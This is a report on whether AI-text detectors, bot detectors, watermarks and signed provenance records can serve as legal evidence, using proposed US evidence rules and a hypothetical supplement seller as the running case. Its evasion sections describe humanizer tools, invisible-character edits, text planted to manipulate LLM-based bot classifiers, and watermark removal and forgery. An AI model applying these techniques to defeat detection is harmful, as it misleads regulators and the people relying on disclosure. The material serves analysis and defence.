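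According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, 59 written comments arrived by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" covered far too much. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, also called the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) worried instead that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Several commenters feared that a rule for evidence offered without an expert would be read as permission to omit the expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the argument for the rule, that AI output often does an expert's job and should get the scrutiny an expert would.

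The main disagreement was over whether the gap is real. The Department of Justice said that parties were not yet offering AI conclusions without an expert, and that judges could already demand one. A federal defender replied that her colleagues were seeing such evidence now. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents. By that distinction, a plain export of the supplement account's messages would count as a copy, and the detector's score would count as an inference.

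On 7 May 2026 the committee favored a revised version. It replaces "machine-generated evidence" with a definition of artificial intelligence that includes systems that make predictions, which would cover a detector. It also drops the exemption for simple instruments, requires notice to the other side, and writes out Rule 702's four requirements. The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

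The draft committee note also covers systems that nobody can explain. A court should usually find their methods unreliable, but the party offering the output can overcome this with expert testimony on how the system was trained and studies showing a low error rate. This seems right for detectors, because their individual scores are often impossible to explain in words. The note separately covers trade secrets, where somebody could explain the system but has chosen not to. The question there is whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works.

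The committee liked the revised text but wanted to hear from technical experts and practicing lawyers before releasing it for another round of comment. Proskauer attributes the pause to the Standing Committee's meeting of 3–4 June, but Furman's report shows that the Advisory Committee had already decided on it in May.

The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa says the panel included Anderson, a Meta product manager and several forensic specialists, and that deepfakes got most of the attention afterward. It is unclear what, if anything, the committee decided about Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. Even if the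 rule survives, it was still more than three years from taking effect in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), so a regulator bringing a case now has to work with the older rules.

The deepfake proposal, draft Rule 901(c), could also affect such a case. If the seller presented enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the regulator's screenshots were AI fabrications, the regulator would have to show that they were more likely than not authentic. An allegation alone would not be enough. The seller might use an image detector as evidence, and the regulator would then have to explain why detectors are unreliable. Such disputes are still rare. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, 15 had seen a deepfake challenge.

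### Instruments that already support penalties

Governments and sports bodies have long imposed serious consequences on people based on imperfect measurements. The rules below are examples from particular jurisdictions, and the details differ elsewhere.

| Instrument | Control on error | Right to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras (Germany) | Approved design, regular calibration, and a deduction of 3 km/h for speeds up to 100 km/h or 3% above that | The driver can seek measurement data that is not in the case file and hire an expert |
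| Breath tests (California) | Two samples that agree within 0.02 grams per 210 liters of breath; an accuracy check every 10 days or 150 subjects | The driver can dispute the procedure, and can give blood or urine for a later test |
| Athlete Biological Passport (international sport) | A statistical cut-off, then a unanimous opinion from three experts | The athlete can offer an explanation to the experts, then contest the case at a hearing and on appeal |
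| Sampling in Medicare audits (US) | A random sample, with the claim usually set at the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval | The provider can dispute each sampled claim and the statistics |

A radar camera sends out a wave of known frequency $f$ and measures how much a vehicle moving toward it at speed $v$ shifts the echo. With $c$ for the speed of light, the shift is

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{2vf}{c}$$

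A radar speed camera measures a Doppler shift, which is about 4.4 kHz at 24 GHz and 100 km/h. A laboratory can produce the same shift and check whether the camera reads it correctly. German courts therefore treat an approved, calibrated and properly operated camera as a standardized procedure. The prosecution needn't prove the physics each time, and the driver has to give a concrete reason to doubt the reading.

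Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2020 that a fair trial can entitle drivers to data outside the case file, so that they can look for reasons to doubt a speed camera's reading. A year earlier, the constitutional court of the state of Saarland had gone further and overturned a fine because the camera had not stored the raw data needed to check its reading. Most other German courts did not follow that ruling. Storage is much easier for a text detector, since saving the seller's messages costs almost nothing.

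The rules for breath tests allow for error. In England and Wales, the limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 milliliters of breath, but police normally prosecute only at 40 or above, and they must use the lower of two readings. Courts can also be strict about calibration. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), New Jersey's Supreme Court held results from certain machines inadmissible because a police sergeant had skipped a calibration step that required a thermometer traceable to the national measurement institute. No one had to show that a particular reading was wrong. More than 20,000 people had taken tests on those machines.

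The Athlete Biological Passport is a closer comparison, because it also infers a hidden act from unusual values. Software predicts a range for each athlete's blood and steroid values from that athlete's earlier samples. The original guidelines set the cut-off at a specificity of 99.9%, or a false positive rate of 0.1%. The World Anti-Doping Agency's later rules use 99% for a single abnormal value and keep 99.9% for an abnormal sequence. At 99%, 10,000 tests of clean athletes would produce about 100 flags for a single marker. That would be intolerable if a flag meant a ban, but a flag only sends the profile to an expert who doesn't know whose it is. A case goes ahead only if three experts, after considering factors such as altitude and illness, agree that doping is the likely explanation.

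A regulator could copy the sequence of flag, review and penalty, but the review would have to bring in new information. The admissions officers who rated essays by reading them agreed only moderately with GPTZero, and three people rereading the seller's messages would probably do no better.

Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, uses statistics to settle an amount. The law allows its contractors to extrapolate only after finding a sustained or high level of payment error, or after an attempt to educate the provider has failed. Reviewers then examine a random sample of claims against the medical records. If there are $N$ claims in all, and the $n$ sampled ones have a mean overpayment of $\bar{x}$ with standard deviation $s$, the demand is roughly

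$$N\left(\bar{x}-1.28\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

With 10,000 claims, a sample of 100, a mean of \$50 and a standard deviation of \$80, the contractor would demand about \$398,000 instead of \$500,000. The demand recovers money and is not a penalty. More importantly, people have checked every claim in the sample, whereas a detector only produces an estimate for each case, without anyone having checked it.

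In a BOT Act case, the method would work very well for providing evidence that software produced "substantially all" of an account's posts. If the regulator found from server logs that software produced 190 of 200 randomly chosen posts, it could say with 90% confidence that software produced at least about 92% of the account's posts.

### What AI detectors lack

Two text detectors can disagree completely about the seller's messages even when both are working properly, because machine-likeness has no definition apart from the detector that scores it. Two working speed cameras, by contrast, should agree because they measure a physical quantity.

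Text detectors also lack a reference standard. A technician can test a breathalyzer every year on gas with a known concentration of alcohol. The nearest equivalent for a text detector is writing from before ChatGPT, which becomes less representative each year as people's writing habits change. Some people may now be picking up phrasing from chatbots.

A retest is hard to arrange as well. Rerunning the detector on the same messages repeats the first measurement, whereas a second breath sample provides a new one. The seller could write something new under supervision, but the setting would be unfamiliar and she would know what the test was for.

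Finally, an operator can reword messages until the detector passes them, whereas a driver can't change the chemistry a breath test relies on. Athletes can adapt to doping tests too. In a 2011 experiment by Michael Ashenden and colleagues, ten volunteers took small doses of the blood-boosting drug EPO for up to 12 weeks, and the passport software flagged none of them. Such adaptation mostly lets guilty people escape and doesn't by itself make innocent people more likely to be flagged. But it lowers the true positive rate, so a likelihood ratio measured last year may overstate the strength of a flag as evidence today.

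### Access to the software

*State v. Pickett* (2021) is the leading decision on whether a defendant can inspect secret software. New Jersey prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates whether a person's DNA is present in a mixture from several people. Its developer treated the roughly 170,000 lines of source code as a trade secret and offered the defense a tightly restricted inspection. An appeals court ordered the prosecution to provide the code and related documents under a protective order so that the defense could challenge the program's reliability before trial. The court noted that people examining other DNA programs had found errors. Courts elsewhere have ruled differently, including a California appeals court that let the same developer keep the code secret in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015).

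The supplement seller would learn less from source code than Pickett's lawyers did, because a neural network's score depends mostly on millions of learned numbers that nobody can usefully read. She would learn more from running the exact version of the detector on her own older writing and on other sellers' messages. The draft note to Rule 707 similarly makes it relevant whether opponents and independent evaluators have access to the system through "meaningfully available research licenses".

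The other difficulty is cost. Pickett faced a murder charge, but the seller could easily have to pay an expert more than her maximum fine. It would be fairer to examine the detector in a single proceeding and let later cases use the findings. New Jersey did this for its breath-test machine in *State v. Chun* (2008). Experts for both sides had the source code examined, and the state's Supreme Court then approved the machine for general use, with conditions. A detector that changes every few months would need repeated reviews, which is a good reason for a regulator to insist on a fixed version.

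### What to file with a detector result

The draft note to Rule 707 lists things a court should normally consider, including representative training data, validation in similar circumstances, records that allow an audit, and independent evaluation. It has no legal force, but a regulator that can answer those questions will be well placed under Rule 702 too. It should file at least the following:

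- **The version.** This means the product, release number, settings and date of the run, with the vendor's written commitment to keep that release available until all appeals are over.
- **The threshold.** The filing should give the cut-off, who chose it and when, and how many flagged messages it took to flag the account. A threshold chosen after someone had seen the seller's score deserves very little trust.
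- **Validation on a comparable population.** The filing should say how many people the test covered and how closely they and their texts resemble the seller and her messages. The false positive rate should come with its upper confidence limit, and preferably from someone other than the vendor.
- **The raw input.** The regulator should preserve the exact text it submitted, explain how it selected the messages, and disclose every score it obtained.
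- **A competent witness.** The investigator who ran the software can say what was pasted in and what came out. Someone else has to explain how the developers trained and tested the detector, and admit under questioning that a score for wording can't show who pressed send.

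## How operators avoid detection, and what that does to proof

Most of the error rates so far come from tests on bots that nobody was trying to hide. An operator who breaks the law by not disclosing a bot also has a reason to evade the detector. Operators can alter the text, make the software behave more like a person, or have a person do part of the work. All of these lower the true positive rate without reducing the number of humans the detector wrongly flags.

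### Rewritten text

*Humanizers* are tools that reword AI text so that detectors score it as human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial humanizer on the abstracts of 642 academic papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. A language model lightly edited each abstract, edited it again with the article as context, and wrote a new one from the article alone. The team scored every version with Pangram and GPTZero, ran them all through the humanizer, and scored them again.

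| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 papers | Pangram, 2023–25 papers | GPTZero, 2013–15 papers | GPTZero, 2023–25 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0.0% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Light AI edit | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions, after humanizing | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The flags on recent originals aren't necessarily errors, because some of those authors may have used AI. But the detectors flagged lightly edited abstracts roughly 9 to 43 times as often as humanized ones. If the supplement seller writes her own messages and has a chatbot polish them, these detectors could be far more likely to flag her than a competitor who automates everything and pays for a humanizer.

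The study is a limited guide to her case. It used abstracts rather than sales messages, and its "light" edit went beyond grammar because Karr and colleagues prompted for better and more human-sounding prose. They also tested only one humanizer and didn't check whether its output kept the original meaning.

Humanizers vary a lot in how well they evade detection. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, examined a public benchmark from October 2026 in which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 such tools. On a scale where 1 means human, the tools' average scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, so a few barely work. Ten of the 11 also changed or dropped a number or name in at least 20% of the documents. A seller who humanizes her dosage instructions may publish the wrong dose, an error that is much easier to prove than automation.

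Some alterations change only the underlying characters, so a reader sees no difference. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) applied these and other alterations to human text as well as AI text. With each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, the false positive rate on altered human texts reached 100% in the worst cases. Ordinary formatting can also alter human text, so a regulator should clean a message before scoring it and keep both versions. Cleaning fully reversed the invisible insertions in the study, but it couldn't undo changes in wording.

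### Disguised accounts and browsing agents

Account detectors also use the profile and posting history, but the operator controls much of that too. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) gave three small language models the profiles and posts of 2,000 Twitter accounts, half of them bots. Two classified about 90% of the accounts correctly, while the third did little better than guessing.

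The researchers then tampered with the bots' content without using the models' internals. Rewriting the posts to seem more legitimate reduced one good model's average accuracy to between 57% and 64%, and the other's to between 81% and 89%. Planting text meant to manipulate the model reading the account did more damage, reducing accuracy to between 42% and 57%, a loss of more than 48 percentage points at worst.

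A combined defense, which used several models to look for tampering before classifying the account, kept accuracy at 86%. That is a good recovery but far from enough for a regulator. The defended system caught 85.5% of bots and wrongly flagged 13.0% of humans. In the earlier scan of a million accounts, it would flag about 17,100 bots and 127,700 humans, so only 12% of the flagged accounts would be bots. Without an attack, that share would have been 13%.

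Browsing agents can also imitate people. The seven agents that Wang and colleagues easily identified with FP-Agent were existing products that weren't built to hide. In July, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) reported that three detectors trained only to separate humans from bots classified 30% to 39% of agent sessions as human. Detectors with a separate category for agents identified every agent session, even when the agent replayed recordings of real people's pointer movements. But by November, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) had reported that released detectors classified more thoroughly disguised agents as human, although the timing between actions remained a possible clue.

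### Sharing the work with a human

An operator can write the public posts herself and leave private messages to software, or have an employee approve each draft. Detectors often miss text that mixes human and machine writing. Research cited by Wang, Zhu and Chen found that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, at a 1% false positive rate, caught 91–94% of text that a model generated directly but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

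Sharing the work between a person and an AI can also take an account outside the disclosure duty in both California and the EU. An operator may comply with the law by paying someone to review every draft properly, but not by paying someone to click "send" without reading.

A detector that labels text "AI" or "human" can't tell these two operators apart. As Schnell points out, the label depends on how the developers classified training texts that both people and AI had worked on, and their rule may have little to do with what the detector's user wants to know.

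### A limit on every detector

The more closely machine output resembles human output, the less any detector can achieve. *Total variation distance*, or TV, measures how far apart the two sources are. If $M(x)$ and $H(x)$ are the probabilities that the machine and the human produce text $x$, then

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |M(x)-H(x)|$$

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two sources of text are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. It is also the largest amount by which any detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate.

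The AUROC is the area under the *ROC curve*, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Averaging the largest possible true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the limit that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le \frac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

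If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which is not much better than guessing. The detector in the running example, which catches 90% of bots and flags 1% of humans, is possible only if TV is at least 0.89.

Some flags can still be reliable when TV is low, because the limit only restricts how many bots a detector can catch at a given false positive rate. Suppose a fifth of a bot's messages are ones no human would write, such as a chatbot's stock refusals, and the rest are exactly like human messages. TV is then 0.2, but a detector could still flag that fifth without flagging any humans. However, a careful operator removes those revealing messages.

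Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between text from real bots and text from real supplement sellers. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV for simplified versions of text from GPT-2, an early language model, and found that it shrank as the model got larger.

The limit also applies only to detectors that classify a text by its content. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed that providers search their stored outputs for a match, a method that doesn't depend on how human the text looks. But Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing cut the accuracy of such a search from 100% to below 60%.

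### One message or a whole history

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a regulator looking at a social media account has many texts to examine. If the posts are independent and the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is above zero for one post, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 as posts are added. The number of posts needed for reliable detection grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the single-post distance, so halving that distance requires about four times as many posts. In one experiment, using two texts from the same source instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97, though the machine texts came from GPT-2.

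Combining flags across many posts can provide much stronger evidence than a single flag. Suppose a detector flags 30% of bots' posts and 20% of humans' posts, so one flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Over 200 independent posts, a bot would average 60 flags and a human 40. If the regulator acts only on accounts with at least 60 flagged posts, it catches about 53% of bots and 0.05% of humans. If 2% of all accounts are bots, about 96% of the accounts it acts on will be bots.

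But this assumes that the detector flags every human's posts at the same rate. Schnell notes that people's styles differ, so there is no single distribution of human writing. Suppose one human in a hundred writes in a way that the detector flags 30% of the time. About 53% of those people would cross the line too, which raises the overall false positive rate to 0.58% and lowers the positive predictive value to 65%. Collecting more posts would not help, because it would only measure their style more precisely. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to posts that depend on one another, but still compare one human distribution with one machine distribution.

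A single private message is still much weaker evidence than the account's history. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's true positive rate fell from 72% to 32% at a false positive rate of about 1%. Another detector, RADAR, wrongly flagged 61% of the shortened human texts. The account's history is also closer to what the BOT Act regulates. But a regulator may be able to see only the public posts, and if a human wrote some of them, the history doesn't come from a single source.

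### Who still gets caught

Suppose four-fifths of bot operators evade the detector completely and the rest take no precautions. In the running example, the true positive rate falls from 90% to 18%. The table shows how this and other true positive rates affect the scan of a million accounts, 2% of them bots, with a false positive rate of 1%.

| True positive rate | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Positive predictive value |
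|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 64.7% |
| 45% | 9,000 | 9,800 | 47.9% |
| 18% | 3,600 | 9,800 | 26.9% |
| 4% | 800 | 9,800 | 7.5% |

When the detector flags only 18% of bots, nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts belong to humans, and all 3,600 flagged bots belong to careless operators. The other 16,400 bots escape. The regulator might not notice, because the total number of flags falls from 27,800 to 13,400, which could look like improving compliance. The lack of a flag is also almost no evidence that an account is human, since it lowers the chance that the account is a bot only from 2% to 1.7%.

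Lowering the threshold to catch more bots would make the flags less reliable, because the evidence against the newly flagged accounts is usually the weakest. Suppose a lower threshold catches 30% of bots instead of 18%, but flags 5% of humans instead of 1%. It flags 2,400 more bots and 39,200 more humans, and the share of flagged accounts that are bots drops to 10.9%.

Detectors may be unable to catch some disguised text. In the study by Karr and colleagues, humanized versions of the recent abstracts had average Pangram scores of 0.03 to 0.04, far below the threshold of 0.5.

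### Publishing how the detector works

Operators who know how a detector works can adjust their messages until it stops flagging them. An accused seller needs much the same details to show that the detector misclassifies her writing style, so publishing that information helps both.

Keeping the regulator's detector secret probably does less to stop evasion than one might expect. In *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?*, Zheng (2026) found that rewriting tuned to one Chinese-language detector also evaded three others at least 99% of the time, and could steer a document's score close to a chosen percentage. An operator can therefore practice on any similar detector. The seller can't rely on a substitute, because a different detector might not make the same mistake about her messages. Secrecy could easily hurt her more than it hurts the people it is meant to stop.

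A sensible compromise would be for the regulator to publish the detector's error rates and test methods, and let an accused party's expert run the exact version of the detector used under a protective order, but not offer the public unlimited scoring. The regulator can also safely publish some defenses, such as stripping out invisible characters, which works even if operators know about it.

### Why error rates need a date

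Orenstein and Birman repeated their basic test about six months later, without any attack, and found that the accuracy of the two useful models had fallen by 6 and 10 percentage points. Older detection methods can also fail on text from newer generators. Wang, Zhu and Chen had 2026 models rewrite human texts in a deliberately AI-like style, and Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worse than guessing on the rewritten texts, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. Evasion tools also become less effective over time. Shill and Nandi found that a well-known paraphraser from 2023 now reduces Binoculars' true positive rate only from 74% to 68%.

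A regulator should therefore date every error rate and repeat the tests regularly, using current generators and humanizers as well as human writing with and without AI polishing. This conflicts somewhat with a court's need for a fixed version of the detector. The regulator can keep the old version for open cases, but it must test that version on the kinds of bots and evasion tools in use when the seller's messages appeared. If the vendor has tested only undisguised text, the regulator should also calculate the positive predictive value for a range of lower true positive rates.

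## Watermarks, signed records and agent credentials as proof

A style detector infers a text's origin from its wording, which an operator can change. A mark or signature that the software added when it produced the output can be far stronger evidence. Some language models leave a watermark in their choice of words that a matching tool can detect later. Image generators often attach a signed record to the file, and some browsing agents sign the requests they send to websites. But this evidence usually exists only if the company that built the model or agent chose to create it, and it rarely identifies the person using the software.

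### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described one of the simplest designs. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the software takes these steps:

1. It uses a secret key and the previous token to set a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the model's whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share, $\gamma$, might be half.
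3. The software slightly raises the score of every green token, and the model then picks its next token in the usual way.

The boost has little effect when only one word fits. After "Barack", a model will almost always write "Obama", whichever list it is on. But if "deep", "restful" and "good" would all suit a sentence about sleep, the model will favor the ones on the green list. The lists change from token to token, so readers don't notice a pattern.

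Anyone with the key can test a text without access to the model. The tester rebuilds the lists from the text itself and counts the green tokens. If $G$ of the $T$ tokens are green, the score is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the average for a writer who knows nothing about the lists, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that writer's count. Suppose the regulator tests 200 tokens from the supplement account with $\gamma$ = 0.5 and finds 140 green ones. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so $z$ = 40/7.07 ≈ 5.66. A human would reach 140 by chance in about one text in 130 million.

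Testers normally set a threshold for $z$ in advance. At $z$ > 4, the theoretical false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. In the earlier scan of a million accounts, such a test would wrongly match about 29 of the 980,000 humans. Even if only 5% of the bots, or 1,000 accounts, used the watermarked model, the test would catch 984 of those accounts, and 97% of its matches would be correct. A style detector that caught so few bots would mostly flag humans.

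### What the false positive rate depends on

A style detector's false positive rate comes from a sample of human writers and may not hold for people unlike them. A watermark's rate comes mainly from the random lists, which the tester understands completely. A seller who writes plain, predictable English has no particular reason to favor green tokens, so the watermark avoids the main cause of false flags on the TOEFL essays. The calculation still depends on some assumptions that real texts can violate.

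The formula treats every token as a separate draw, but a repeated phrase gets the same score each time. If the key makes "Obama" green after "Barack", a human-written article about Barack Obama gains a green token each time the full name appears. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example of 256 tokens of unmarked text whose repeated tokens gave it a chance probability of 10<sup>-21</sup>.

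The usual remedy for repeated text is to count each combination of a token and its preceding context only once. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that this brought the measured false positive rate back into line with the theoretical rate. In *ByteMark* (2026), a test that counted every repeat flagged 5.1% of Chinese and 4.0% of German human-written texts, at a threshold that should have flagged 2.28%. The supplement seller probably ends dozens of messages with the same slogan, so a tester who skipped this correction could easily accuse her wrongly.

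A watermark's false positive rate also depends on its key. A provider picks one key and uses it for everything, but most theoretical guarantees average over all the keys it could have picked. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider that picked one of the bad keys would wrongly flag one human text in ten.

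In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 keys for each watermark they studied and tested them on large collections of unmarked text to find keys that produced too many false positives. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, about one green-list key in ten exceeded 1.5% on ordinary web text and on computer code. Common word pairs seem to explain this. If a key puts many of the words that usually follow "the" on the green list, ordinary English will score too high.

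They solve this with a stricter threshold derived from Markov's inequality. If the false positive rate averages at most $p$ across keys, then the share of keys with a rate above $\sqrt{p}$ is at most $\sqrt{p}$. For the supplement account's 140 green tokens, $p$ is about 1 in 130 million and $\sqrt{p}$ is about 1 in 11,000. The regulator can therefore say that a human text had less than a 1 in 11,000 chance of matching this well, unless the provider drew a key with a rate above $\sqrt{p}$. The chance of drawing such a key was also less than 1 in 11,000.

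That is a worst-case bound, and the true chance is probably much smaller. Even so, the bound is about a tenth of the 0.097% limit that the running example required for a 95% probability, so a careful expert loses little by quoting it instead of 1 in 130 million. Dao and colleagues found that, with a 1% target, the stricter threshold left no bad green-list keys and still caught 99.3% of long watermarked passages (1,000 tokens).

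### SynthID and its detectors

Google developed SynthID-Text and uses it for Gemini. Claude's watermark is a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). SynthID replaces the green list with a knockout tournament, and *MirrorMark* (2026) describes it in detail. In a three-round version, the model draws eight candidate tokens from its usual probabilities. The software pairs them at random, and the token with the higher secret score in each pair advances. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. A tester with the key recalculates the scores for a text's tokens and checks whether they are unusually high.

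There are two main ways to make that check. One averages the scores and compares the average with what chance would produce, much like the green-list test. The other uses a classifier trained on marked and unmarked examples, with a threshold set on a sample of unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026) avoided the classifier, partly because a classifier learns from whatever texts are in its training set.

This gives the trained version the same weakness as a style detector. Dao and colleagues set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate on general web text, then ran it on Python code that no watermarked model had written. All 1,000 keys had false positive rates above 1.5% on the code, and the average key flagged more than a third of it. On about half of their text collections, almost no keys exceeded 1.5%, while on the others almost all did. With the averaging version, no more than 5.1% of keys exceeded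 that rate on any collection.

Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses the trained version in practice, but they couldn't confirm it. Supplement messages look nothing like Python and not much like general web pages. A regulator that receives a "watermark found" report should therefore ask which kind of test produced it and what text the provider used to set the threshold.

The regulator will also need the provider's help to run any test. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to establish without the key whether a Claude model carries the watermark that Anthropic says it does. A published test found no watermark in ten setups, although it did detect SynthID in a model on Desyatirikov's own computer. A redesigned test found a suspicious shift in Claude's word choices, but Claude had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the conditions, so the planned analysis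 was inconclusive. An unwatermarked model from another company also produced an equally large shift. A regulator that finds no sign of a watermark from the outside therefore can't conclude that the provider broke its duty to mark.

### Short messages, editing and translation

A watermark is harder to detect in short text. If 21 of the 30 tokens in a private message are green, the share is the same 70% as before, but a message written by a human would have at least that many green tokens about one time in 47. Factual statements weaken the signal further because they leave the model little choice of words. Anthropic gives the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* as an example. A reply that states only the price, ingredients and delivery time of a supplement might carry almost no watermark.

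The regulator can get around this by pooling messages. Twenty messages of 30 tokens, with 70% of the tokens green, give a $z$ of 9.8, provided that the tester selects the messages in advance and counts repeated phrases once. If software wrote only half of the messages and the seller wrote the rest, about 60% of the tokens would be green and $z$ would still be 4.9, which would occur by chance about once in 2 million tries. Such a match is excellent evidence that software wrote some of the text, but very weak evidence of how much of the activity was automated, which matters under the BOT Act.

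A watermark is easier to detect when the model chose more of the words. If the seller asks Claude to fix only her grammar, nearly all the words remain hers, and the few corrections may leave no detectable mark. If she writes in Spanish and Claude translates, Claude chooses every English word and the full watermark appears. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same concern about companies that use Claude to clean up or translate press releases their staff wrote.

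Watermarks remove the unfairness to people who write simple English themselves, but they may create another for people who rely on a chatbot to write in English at all, because those people's text will match. The match correctly shows that software chose the words but, like a style detector's flag, it doesn't prove that software runs the account. Anthropic warns that its watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

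### Removal, forgery and open models

Light editing rarely removes a watermark. In the strictest version of the green-list scheme, which bars red tokens completely, someone who knows the lists and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens can turn at most 400 red, because each change can make both the new token and the one after it red. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a $z$-score of 6.3.

*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of removing six watermarks, including SynthID. On its main set of texts, having another language model rewrite the whole passage gave the best combination of removal and acceptable quality for all six watermarks. A humanizer that an operator buys to fool style detectors will therefore often remove the watermark as well, even if the operator doesn't know it is there.

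Forging a watermark is a bigger concern for innocent people than removing one. Li and colleagues describe attackers who query a watermarked model repeatedly, work out which tokens it favors, and write text that the detector accepts as watermarked. In tests on the green-list scheme, the detector accepted nearly all the texts from one such method, and roughly half of them also passed an automatic quality check. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which a commercial provider may not reveal.

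An easier forgery requires no technical skill. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, an independent study for the European Commission, points out that a mark that survives editing also survives malicious editing. A competitor could have a chatbot write a harmless sales message, insert a false medical claim, and send it to the regulator, with the real watermark intact, as something the supplement account had posted. The regulator can protect the seller by collecting messages directly from the account instead of accepting text pasted by the complainant.

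Puccetti found that marks that survive editing can be forged, while marks that nobody can forge are easy to delete. No method met all of the AI Act's requirements, though several came close to meeting them individually.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger gap. Google offers SynthID Text to outside developers as a step they add to the software that runs a model, so an operator who runs the model herself can leave it out. A developer can instead build the watermark into the model's weights, as Puccetti recommends for these models, but the operator may be able to weaken it by training the model further. Some paid services also let customers choose whether to watermark. According to Dao and colleagues, OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, is optional for developers who use its models through its programming interface, which is how an operator would normally build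 a bot.

### Signed records in files

Pictures and documents can carry a *provenance record*, a signed statement stored with the file as metadata. Most large AI companies use a format called C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), whose records are also known as Content Credentials. When an image generator makes the supplement account's portrait, its software can record which tool made the picture and what the tool did. The software also calculates a *hash*, a short code derived from the image data that changes if anyone alters the image. It then signs both the statement and the hash with a private key that the company keeps secret.

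To verify the record, a checker recalculates the hash from the picture, tests the signature with the company's public key, and checks the certificate that links the key to the company. If all three checks pass, it is close to certain, barring a stolen key, that the company signed this statement about this exact picture and that nobody has changed the picture since. There is no false positive rate to dispute, because forging the signature without the key is practically impossible.

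A company can sign a statement that is inaccurate or incomplete. A record may show only that a tool handled a file, so a genuine photograph that the seller edited with an AI tool might carry that tool's signature. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a credential as a sign that Claude processed the file, and warns that a detected mark doesn't confirm the content's full history.

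These records are also easy to lose. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or screenshotting a file, or changing its format, can remove them. Social networks commonly resize profile pictures, so the portrait could lose its record without the seller trying to hide anything. Ordinary pasted text can't carry such a record. A negative result from one company's checker is even weaker evidence that AI wasn't used. OpenAI's checker, for example, looks only for signals from OpenAI's tools, and the company says it can miss OpenAI's content if the signal has degraded.

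If the portrait's record survives, it could nearly settle a case under the laws on AI-generated people in advertisements, but it would not be evidence of who or what answers the account's private messages.

### The EU Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark their output, and the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* of June 2026 explains how. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group responsible for its marking rules. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. About 190 organizations had signed by mid-August, according to Anthropic, one of the signatories.

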